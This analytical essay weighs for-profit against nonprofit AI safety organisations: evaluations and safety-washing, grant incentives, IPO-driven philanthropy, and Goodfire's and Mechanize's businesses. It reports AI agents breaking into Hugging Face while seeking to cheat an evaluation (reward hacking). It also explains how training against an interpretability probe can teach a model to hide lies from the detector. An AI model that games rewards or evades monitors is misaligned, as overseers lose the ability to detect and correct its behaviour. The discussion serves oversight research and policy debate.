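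A safer tool may not reduce the number of accidents. Suppose a business will tolerate 20 serious incidents a year, and each of its agents has a 4% chance of causing one. It will run about 500 agents. If a new monitor halves the chance to 2%, the business can run 1,000 agents and still have 20 incidents. Twice as much of its work then depends on AI, and the lab that supplies the agents has roughly doubled its sales. A lab could similarly use a new alignment technique to train more powerful models at the same level of risk.

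Visible failures also make people more willing to support regulation. If AI systems stop making obvious mistakes but still make hidden ones, the public may relax too early.

Supporters of safety companies sometimes concede the critics' main premise, that making AI safer helps it develop faster. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues for safety startups by comparing them to the cybersecurity industry. It values that industry at $300 billion and credits it with enabling the internet economy to grow. It also warns that unless the risks of AI come down, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall." People who want AI development to stall will take this as a reason not to found a safety company.

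One reply is that labs race for money and because governments see AI as a matter of national security, so they would race with or without better monitors. This is a good answer to the idea that safety research makes labs feel they have permission to race, but a weaker answer to the concern about sales, because more reliable products bring in more money, which is one of the reasons labs race.

AE Studio replies that any capabilities progress a safety startup makes by accident will be negligible, because orders of magnitude more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment. One of the essay's coauthors guessed in 2024 that voluntary restraint by people who care about safety slows capabilities by at most 5% and probably halves safety progress. At 5%, capabilities progress that would otherwise take five years takes about three months longer. The coauthor was already assuming that these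 people have an outsized influence on research, as Habryka's argument would suggest.

If the coauthor is even roughly right, holding back gives up more than it gains. But the numbers are about research, and the worry about the brake is also about adoption. If thousands of businesses installed a monitor, they could send much more money to the labs even if the monitor contributed nothing to the science of AI.

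A stronger answer is that everyday failures won't slow AI deployment for long anyway. Labs have strong commercial reasons to stop their products from deleting customers' files, and they have more people and money for the work than any startup. If they are going to fix these failures themselves, a founder who refuses to help gains very little time. But that also means a startup's monitor for everyday failures makes less difference.

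Whether the objection applies depends on the product. A tool that prevents common mistakes makes people more willing to use AI, while a test that shows a new model is hiding its aims gives a lab or a government a reason to stop. Nonprofits can do either kind of work, and a charity that published a free method for making agents reliable would encourage deployment as effectively as any company. Selling matters because customers mostly pay for tools that help them use AI, and few businesses will pay for a reason not to.

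### Safety-washing

The fifth objection is that even when a test could give a lab a reason to stop, the lab can use it to improve its reputation and then carry on. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes this argument most fully. It was written in early 2026 by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and it criticizes the nonprofit evaluator METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo. METR and the Institute have never sold shares, and the essay complains that evaluators use charitable and public money to do the labs' testing for free. So it objects to outside evaluation in general, whoever pays for it.

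The essay argues that an evaluation reduces risk only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Apollo's published account of how its work would help assumed that regulations would require outside audits, and action when the results were worrying. The author says no such regulation existed, and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

It goes on to argue that evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else. The author thinks that in this situation companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing. Evaluators instead assume that a lab may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Outsiders can't show that a model is safe either, and the British institute states that its tests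 aren't meant to designate any system as "safe".

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and officials talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, which can make test results more reassuring than they should be. The US standards agency NIST defines a technical standard as an agreed way of doing something that experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. An AI evaluation may have no such agreement behind it. It measures performance on a chosen task, and the company selling the model often helped choose that task. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, for example, the result gave little indication of whether it could do a lawyer's job.

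Companies then use evaluations, including honestly reported ones, as advertising and as evidence about whether the government needs to step in. Abdu and Jacobs think this moves authority from regulators and specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights to AI experts.

The labs' own reports suggest that a weak case for safety can still look respectable. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used test results to argue that their models weren't too dangerous. The models often seemed to do well on tests related to biological weapons and hacking, but the companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety. They also failed to draw out the models' full abilities, so the tests underestimated the danger. A lab can benefit from having run tests, whatever the results, if readers don't look at the details.

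Even an accurate evaluation result may do harm by reassuring people too much. One commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* imagined telling someone who doesn't follow AI that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe. The statement would be true, but the listener might stop worrying and later wish that someone had urged them to take the subject seriously while there was time.

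Other commenters thought the essay was wrong about regulation. One listed laws in the European Union, South Korea and several American states, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such rules passed. Another described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which lawmakers can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. Once evaluators have worked out their methods, this commenter argued, a law only needs to make compulsory what labs already do voluntarily.

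The commenter who listed the laws also answered the point about the burden of proof by comparing AI to medicines. American companies could once sell drugs without proving that they were safe or effective. Since 1962 companies have had to prove both before selling a drug, but that law followed public outrage over a disaster and built on decades of weaker rules. On this view, evaluators are helping to lay similar groundwork for AI.

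These replies show that evaluations can help bring about regulation, but not that regulation would have come later or been weaker without them. The essay's author wants a ban on dangerous systems, which goes much further than the laws on the list, and believes the people and money devoted to evaluations could have gone into campaigning for one. Neither side offers much evidence about what lawmakers would have done otherwise.

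AE Studio expects safety-washing to increase and points out that it also happens in nonprofits and government regulation. It thinks the best response is to take part, because if serious people stay away, labs will find less serious people to test their models. That prediction about labs is probably right. But an evaluator also needs to be able to stop working with a lab that misuses its name, and this is harder for a company than for a charity. Both would lose access to the lab's models, but the company would also lose the income that pays its staff.

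## The case for starting as a nonprofit

Supporters of the third position want more safety organisations but would rather have donors fund them, at least at the start, partly because this leaves the organisations free to walk away from a lab.

Woods, the career adviser, tells people they can found a safety company but should try a nonprofit first. She argues that in AI safety it is relatively easy to think you are helping while making things worse. She allows one main exception. If the research is so expensive that only a handful of funders could realistically pay for it, and they all dislike the founder, a company may be the only option left.

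Carol of Manifund rejects any default and would choose the legal form based on who benefits and whether they can pay. In practice this puts Carol close to the supporters of companies, because donations are only a fallback. Hobbhahn would choose by subject and leave theory and most governance work to nonprofits.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, argued in November 2025 that the field gives researchers more status and better pay than people who build organisations, so potential founders become researchers or leave. He wants more founders, whether they start companies or charities. He advises new founders to apply to incubators and grantmakers, and to talk to investors when they can see a plausible path to revenue. In many cases, that will mean starting on grants.

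Starting on grants also leaves founders more options. A charity can sell its work to a new company at a fair price, as happened when Apollo left its sponsor. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, also began as a nonprofit, and both organisations said they changed form to grow. Turning a company into a nonprofit is much harder, since its investors would have to give up their claim on its profits. But a nonprofit can't offer its engineers shares, and a rival may sign up the customers before the nonprofit converts.

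Some work may never attract customers. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he argued that donors should pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it. His example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger says organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

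Redwood's funding also weakens the argument that only investors can provide large sums. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, more than twice what AIUC, the insurance startup, had raised at its launch.

### What grants do to an organisation

Woods's claim that donors distort incentives only slightly is the most important part of the argument. Nobody has measured the distortion, and its size depends on how grants work.

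Suppose a nonprofit has a one-year grant, and its funder takes four months to decide on the next one. The director has to apply again by month eight. Much of the research is still unfinished then, so the funder has to judge the application mainly by whether the plan sounds sensible and the team seems capable. Even if everyone involved is honest and cares only about safety, a director who understands this will choose projects that are easy to explain and will yield something presentable by month eight.

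The small number of funders makes it worse. A software company with a thousand equal customers can easily lose one, but a nonprofit that gets 80% of its budget from one foundation has to close, or nearly so, if a single grantmaker stops believing in it. Its director will think hard before publishing something that the grantmaker considers misguided. And if most organisations in a field apply to the same foundation, the field ends up with that foundation's blind spots. Startups can have the same problem. One that sells tests to frontier labs may have three or four customers, who are just as hard to replace as a foundation and have more to lose from unfavourable findings.

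Having a second funder doesn't always help. Someone at Manifund described trying to raise money for two of its own projects and being delayed for weeks to months while funders each asked why the other wasn't paying. Each donor has a reason to wait, because they get the same benefit if somebody else pays. Investors in a promising startup compete to invest, because those who do own part of the company.

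Grantmakers can also hold back organisations that are doing well. Kidd accuses them of sometimes doing this deliberately because they believe fast growth is risky. By his figures, applications from would-be researchers to MATS grew by 80% a year, while the number of researchers put to work grew by only 25%. At that rate, the field would grow to about six times its size in eight years, but Kidd wants it to become ten to a hundred times larger.

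But the caution that frustrates Kidd is also the main protection that Woods hopes to get from donors. A grantmaker who suspects that a project will speed up dangerous AI can refuse to fund it. An investor has no such reason to refuse, and may find the project more attractive because it would speed up AI. People who think many safety projects backfire will accept the delays that caution causes more readily than people who think most are harmless.

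Charging users partly solves the problem Mawby and Landes describe, that research can go unused without anyone noticing. Manifund is a nonprofit but covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its site, so it would shrink if people stopped finding the site useful. But the fee has its own bias, because Manifund earns the same 5% on a wasted donation as on an excellent one.

Manifund also proposes that investors fund new organisations up front and that large foundations then offer prizes for work that turned out well. Investors would take the early risk, and foundations would have concrete results to judge. This works best when success is visible. A foundation can check whether labs adopted a monitoring method, but it can't easily check whether the method prevented a disaster.

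More money might solve some of these problems. A grantmaker who used to work at Coefficient replied to Carol that the next few years may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Funders with more money than projects would have less reason to wait for one another. Pay could rise too. The head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year, though a charity still can't match the fortune a successful founder makes from shares.

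Carol doubts that grantmakers lack money. If they are slow because they fear funding something harmful, a bigger budget won't make them faster. A foundation also can't easily hire a hundred times as many people whose judgement it trusts. If its budget grew tenfold and its staff only doubled, each grantmaker would have five times as much to give away. The easiest way to give away more is to make larger grants to organisations they already know, which would help Redwood more than an unknown founder.

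### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety nonprofits have already had a major donor lose his fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they will do the most good. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, and had committed about $160 million by September.

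In November 2022, FTX couldn't meet a rush of customer withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to find money elsewhere. FTX's administrators later tried to recover some of the grants already paid, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

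Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, had paused most new commitments on AI risk and similar causes while it worked out how to respond. The field's two largest funders therefore stopped making most new commitments at almost the same time. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described the movement as still recovering almost four years later.

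Fraud caused FTX's collapse, but a nonprofit can lose its funding this way without any fraud. This can happen if it relies on a donor whose wealth is mostly in one asset and its budget assumes the asset will keep its value.

### The next donors and the two share listings

Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, but the group of donors is now growing. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025. Berger estimates that year's total at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's spending, or roughly $800 million to $1 billion, so the other donors provided at least a fifth. These figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, including global health and animal welfare.

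Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares as planned, the listings would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Berger, speaking to Smith, rounded this up to "$40-ish billion" and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving. He was describing what would follow if Ransohoff's assumptions held, although some coverage presented the figure as his own expectation. He said Coefficient had basically no idea how much of the money would reach it.

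Only one of the two listings, Anthropic's, has taken place. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put its value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. However, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

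OpenAI has postponed its listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, ruled out 2026, saying it would be the wrong moment "given everything happening with safety". The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had been aiming for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

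These fortunes can change quickly. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares reached $114.99 on their first day and closed at just over $97. The founders' pledge was worth about $155 billion at the day's peak and about $131 billion at the close. That $24 billion drop is twelve times what Coefficient expects to give away in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Cutting OpenAI's target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion reduced the implied value of that stake by $39 billion, about as much as all the new donors give in a year in Ransohoff's model.

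A nonprofit can't pay salaries from a pledge, and a founder who hires now in the hope of a grant in 2027 is betting on the share price as well as the grantmaker. So much money may also be hard to spend well. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk's introduction to a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, says the technology industry has a mixed record with windfalls and asks whether there are enough talented people to use this one.

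### Critics who depend on the labs' share price

Stan (2026) worries in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." This overstates the present situation, since Redwood's grant came from a foundation funded mostly by Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But the connection between safety funding and AI companies isn't new. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, is also a major donor to AI safety.

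Suppose a donor owns $100 million of Anthropic shares, has promised all of it to charity, and is considering a $1 million grant to a group campaigning for strict limits on training new models. If the campaign succeeds and the shares fall by 10%, the donor will have almost $10 million less to give away. Even a generous donor might object to that, having planned to spend the money on vaccines or safety research. Pledging the shares to charity therefore doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Selling them would remove the financial part, though the donor might still feel loyal to former colleagues.

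The timing of the money matters too. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise, and donors who hold them will have more to spend just as the danger grows. Philanthropists use the term "mission hedging" for holding investments that gain value when the problem gets worse. If shares fall because AI turns out to be less capable than investors thought, safety groups lose money but also have less to do. If a serious accident caused the fall, however, the public and lawmakers would want independent experts at once, just after those experts' donors had lost much of their wealth.

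The kind of donor also matters. Anthropic's employees are thousands of separate people who needn't agree with one another or with their employer. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), about half of them take part in the company's donation-matching scheme. A nonprofit that offends one of them can ask another. The OpenAI Foundation is a single institution that appoints OpenAI's board, so a group that wants OpenAI to stop training a model would be asking the company's controlling owner to pay for the campaign. Anthropic also plans a fund that will hold 5% of its shares and that it will own outright. Olson reports that the company has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund couldn't pay for political campaigns against Anthropic either.

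Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient, though Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient has less at stake in the companies' rivalry. Even if he is right, most of a safety nonprofit's possible funders could soon depend on the share price of either Anthropic or OpenAI.

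A nonprofit funded by lab shareholders would still be freer than a company that sells to the labs, because a lab cannot directly cancel a shareholder's grant. The nonprofit can also protect itself by asking for multi-year grants, keeping a cash reserve and limiting how much it takes from anyone who still holds lab shares. For a group whose main purpose is to slow the labs down, that limit should probably be close to zero.

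### Matching the work to the form

Woods is right that donors usually judge safety better than customers do, but this matters most for work that customers would judge badly. A bank can tell whether its data has leaked, but not whether a theorem about an AI's goals will matter in ten years, and it has no reason to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Cost matters too, since donors can support five theorists for years but may struggle to fund software for thousands of businesses.

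| Type of work | Form that suits it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as agent foundations | Nonprofit | Nobody can use the results yet, so sales would push researchers towards easier problems. The work is cheap enough for donors. |
| Policy research and campaigning | Nonprofit, with little money from holders of lab shares | The whole public benefits, and success may lower the labs' value. |
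| Training new researchers | Nonprofit, perhaps charging employers a fee | Students often can't pay. Fees would show whether employers value the training, but could favour those that pay most. |
| Tests that could give a lab reason to stop | Nonprofit or government body | The lab has the most to lose from an accurate bad result, so it shouldn't be the main source of income. |
| Routine red-teaming | Company | Labs and businesses want to find these faults, and can soon see whether a tester finds them. |
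| Monitoring ordinary AI agents | Company that publishes what it learns | Businesses will pay, and real use supplies examples of failure. Publishing lets labs use the lessons. |
| Detecting deliberate concealment by AI | Nonprofit first, then perhaps a company | Few customers have seen the problem, so sales can't guide the early research. A working method might sell later. |
| Interpretability | Nonprofit for basic research, company for finished tools | Early results may have no use. Once a tool works, developers can judge it and pay for its upkeep. |
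| Protecting models from theft | Company | The lab loses directly if a thief succeeds, so its interests are close to the public's. |
| Insurance for AI agents | Company | An insurer needs capital to pay claims, and loses money if it misjudges the risks it covers. |
| A new idea with no clear user | Project under a fiscal sponsor | The founder can test the idea, or drop it, before making promises to investors. |

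## What customers pull safety companies toward

Several safety companies have now been selling long enough to show what customers will pay for. The first example is Goodfire, an interpretability company whose founder published his reasoning before he had any customers. A little over two years later, investors valued it at more than a billion dollars.

### Goodfire's plan and its customers

Eric Ho cofounded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. In a forum post from around the end of 2023, he described eleven kinds of business that might help with alignment. He guessed that companies would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. He also expected many alignment startups would need to start with short-term problems and work towards long-term ones later.

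Ho thought the labs were interested in red-teaming, evaluations and labelled data, which he considered a small market with a few large contracts. A monitoring company might one day catch a dangerous capability, but most of what its customers looked for would be mundane. Interpretability software was still at an early stage, but he thought it might sell to companies that had to explain their models' decisions, perhaps to satisfy a regulator.

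He responded to commercial pressure by choosing a business whose way of making money fits its mission as closely as possible. Before he started, he had accepted much of the critics' point about acceleration. He conceded that it is hard to make AI safer without also making it more capable or easier to deploy, and he preferred advancing both safety and capabilities to advancing capabilities alone.

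Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, an engineer from RippleMatch, and Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team. The company has since described its purpose in several ways. In August 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) referred to "demystifying generative AI models" and an aim to "mitigate catastrophic risks". A home page from about early 2025 gave Goodfire's mission as "to solve the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". By March 2025, its *About Us* page had changed this to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI". In May 2026, its stated aim was to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI".

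Goodfire's stated mission changed from solving a problem in early 2025 to building a product in 2026, but the new wording is only weak evidence of mission drift. The company's February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, still describes the mission as solving problems of alignment, transparency and reliability. Companies also rewrite their mission pages to attract staff and customers, so the contracts they sign are better evidence of what they do.

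In that round Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, after raising $50 million in April 2025. An investor who hopes to make ten times their money needs the company to be worth about $12.5 billion, or more if later investors dilute the stake, and a small consultancy for AI labs worried about safety won't reach that value.

Most of Goodfire's known customers have other concerns. In a March 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam said that contracts started at seven figures and came from life sciences, finance, government and other large organisations. Goodfire studied a model that the company Prima Mente had built to detect Alzheimer's disease, and found that the model relied on the length of loose DNA fragments. This gave researchers a new class of biomarkers to investigate. Goodfire also worked on detecting personal data in several languages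 for the Japanese company Rakuten, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

This work is useful, and some of the methods may transfer to more dangerous systems. But people would want a better test for Alzheimer's even if they weren't worried about losing control of AI. Balsam said the company was currently focused on problems that aren't critical to most extreme-risk scenarios.

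### Using interpretability to shape training

Goodfire's most disputed work is what it calls intentional design. Most safety researchers want to use interpretability to inspect a model after training. Goodfire also wants to use it during training, to control what the model learns.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), McGrath gives the example of a model that trains on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate. For each solution, the training algorithm computes a small change to the model's weights. These changes make the model better at maths but also teach it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split each change into labelled parts, so that a developer could keep the maths and discard the pirate voice. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns the voice another way. McGrath says that other algorithms can make the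 selection without this problem.

He would eventually like a second AI system to follow a written set of principles in deciding what the model should learn from each training example. This could matter a great deal for severe risks, because models sometimes learn something much broader and worse than their training data seemed to teach, and developers now mostly find out after training.

In its first, more modest demonstration, Goodfire tried to get a language model to make up fewer facts. It paid for a set of answers that another model had checked by searching the web, and used them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is making something up. When the probe detected an invented fact, the system inserted a phrase that prompted the model to check itself. The probe also supplied a reward during further training, so that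 the model learned to invent less. Together, the two methods halved the model's hallucinations, though McGrath agreed with his interviewer that the inserted phrases accounted for a lot of the improvement.

Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", a name from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose a lie detector catches 90 of every 100 lies a model tells, and the developer penalises the model whenever the detector goes off, until it goes off only 5 times. The model may now tell about 6 lies, or it may still tell 100 and have learned to tell 95 of them in a way the detector doesn't catch. The detector gives the same reading in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

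McGrath agrees that the simplest version fails. If training can adjust the model's internal activity directly in response to the probe, the activity shifts to a form the probe doesn't detect. Goodfire therefore attached the probe to a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, which receives only a single score. That model could still evade the probe by wording false statements so that they go undetected in the copy, but in this experiment it was apparently easier to stop making them. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could even detect hallucinations in the trained model itself, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to hide them.

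Goodfire could verify this result because a model with web search can check whether a claim is true. No equivalent search can show whether a model is hiding its aims. The experiment is therefore good evidence about made-up facts, which customers pay to fix, and much weaker evidence about hidden aims, which worry the critics most.

The founders seem to accept this. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using the technique to make a model less deceptive with current understanding, and might conclude that nobody should ever use it that way. McGrath advised against using it on a frontier model yet. He would first want tests showing that auditors find planted faults at least as well as they would without the new training. He has also proposed using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different, more expensive set for the final inspection. This would help only if the two sets fail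 in different ways, and he acknowledges that many of today's best tools rely on the same assumption about how models store information.

The neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes partly defended the general idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with critics that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but he thinks the human brain does something similar safely enough to be worth studying. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so part of the brain's reward depends on reading the person's beliefs.

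Byrnes argues that this works because the brain keeps beliefs and desires separate. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs it is based on, so there is no direct pressure to hide them. An AI system with the same separation would avoid the most obvious failure. A week later, Byrnes added that it might still come across a deceptive plan that goes undetected, get rewarded for it, and repeat it. Today's language models don't have this separation, so his argument gives little support to Goodfire's current method.

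A Google DeepMind researcher defended this research more directly in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). The post argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown that internal measures should always be avoided. It adds that interpretability can't yet provide a trustworthy lie detector, so the inspection that critics want to protect may not be worth much so far. The researcher worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, because these could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

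Some replies were about selling the technique. One commenter expected labs to adopt anything that appeared to fix bad behaviour unless someone had already proved that it only hid the behaviour. Another objected that Goodfire planned to charge frontier labs for help with this kind of training, and couldn't see where else its investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profits to come from. The DeepMind researcher doubted that this was the plan, because there are only about five such customers and a lab would probably pay no more than $25 million, or 2% of Goodfire's valuation, for the idea before continuing on its own. Companies that adapt open models seemed a better market to the researcher.

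Goodfire has a commercial reason to avoid ruining its tools, since it also sells monitors that depend on them. But McGrath said the company was publishing less than he was comfortable with as a scientist, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it could still withdraw if the work proved dangerous. Both reasons are understandable, but they leave outsiders with less of the evidence they would need to settle the dispute.

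### OpenAI comes looking

The labs soon became more interested than the DeepMind researcher had expected. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) explains that the agents had been trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it as it happens.

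In October, a Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, then argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that models might be much easier to read than most of the field believed. In a famous early example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together, which makes them very hard to untangle. Cammarata argues that they misread this example and others, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collected some doubtful replies. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

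According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That price would have been at least four times investors' February valuation of the company. The article also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to a newsletter from The Information.

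Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. Founders who care about safety would have a good reason to refuse, since a company OpenAI owned would probably stop helping OpenAI's rivals, but founders who expect to be worth $20 billion in two years would refuse too. The decision therefore shows little more than that Goodfire's leaders weren't in a hurry to cash in.

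On 16 November 2026 the two companies announced a different arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company. (Apollo, another of the four, will look for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them.) Goodfire's researchers will use its software to monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work, and he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

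This work is much more relevant to severe risk than detecting personal data for Rakuten. A frontier lab wants to know what its models are learning before it releases them, and a safety company can tell it. Supporters of safety startups can fairly point out that Goodfire could offer this because it had spent two years building a team and a product with investors' money.

The example is less encouraging for two reasons. OpenAI went looking for help after its agents had already broken into another company. The arrangement also brings back the dispute about training. OpenAI hasn't announced that it will reward models for satisfying a probe, which is different from monitoring a run. But if its researchers tried twenty ways of training a model and each time kept the version that set off the fewest alarms, they would be selecting partly for good behaviour and partly for bad behaviour that the alarms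 miss. Twenty choices put far less pressure on the probes than billions of tokens of training, but someone still needs to hold back a few tests that nobody has used to make those choices.

### Mechanize and the market for training environments

Labs pay far more for help making models capable. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work in the economy. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group Besiroglu co-founded that studies trends in AI, such as how much computing power labs use. Many people in AI safety relied on Epoch's figures, and donors concerned about AI risk had paid for much of its work.

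Mechanize sells training environments, starting with software engineering. An environment might contain a copy of a large program, a request for a new feature, and hidden tests that score the result. Besiroglu described the possible market as the total of what people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide.

The reaction in AI safety was largely hostile. Habryka took the announcement as a sign that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities. Others objected that the founders had built their knowledge and reputation at an organisation that safety donors supported, and were now using both to speed up what those donors feared.

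The founders disagree. They argue that automating work would make people enormously richer and bring better medicine sooner, and that even if wages fell, people could live on investments, property and government payments. They also think full automation will come whatever any one company does, because the countries and businesses that adopt it will outcompete the rest. They are unconvinced by the usual arguments that AI will wipe out humanity.

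The founders' claim that automation is inevitable doesn't establish when it will arrive. People who want time to prepare care mostly about whether that happens in five years or fifteen. And if Mechanize doesn't affect when automation arrives, it can't bring the medicines its founders hope for any sooner.

But Mechanize is a poor example of a safety company that customers corrupted, because it never sold safety and its founders had doubts about catastrophe. They had argued publicly for years that critics overstated some of the risks, and they built what someone with those views would build. Mechanize is better evidence for Habryka's point about who gets drawn into this work.

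Prices help explain why training environments attract safety startups that already know how to build evaluations. In September 2025 Anthropic's leaders were reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. The DeepMind researcher could imagine a lab paying at most $25 million for Goodfire's training method, or one fortieth as much. OpenAI's later interest in Goodfire narrows that gap, but an acquisition is a one-time payment, not a budget that suppliers can compete for every year.

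### Where investors have put their money

Investors have also put more money into ordinary business security than into products for severe risks. The table sorts some of the funding announced or reported in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out many companies and is only a rough guide.

| Company | Money raised | What customers mainly buy | Connection to severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $200 million in two rounds | Understanding and adjusting their models | Partial: the same tools can look for deception or reward hacking |
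| Irregular | $80 million | Tests of models' hacking abilities, and protection for labs | Strong: stolen or misused frontier models could do great harm |
| Alice | $140 million | Red-teaming and protection against abuse | Partial: some of the work is for frontier labs |
| Corma | $125 million | AI agents that defend against hackers | Weak, unless AI-driven attacks become catastrophic |
| Noma Security | $100 million | Security for businesses' AI systems | Weak |
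| Straiker | $64 million | Oversight of businesses' AI agents | Weak |
| Geordie AI | $30 million | Oversight of businesses' AI agents | Weak |
| AIUC | $15 million | Certificates and insurance for AI agents | Weak so far |
| Asymptote Labs | $5.5 million | Tracking and blocking agents' actions | Weak |

Corma's round was reported on the same day that *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026) covered OpenAI's interest in Goodfire for a German technology magazine. Only Irregular's product is mainly about dangers from frontier models, and the company accounts for about a tenth of the roughly $760 million in the table. Adding Goodfire and Alice brings the share to a little over half, but much of what those two sell is for ordinary purposes.

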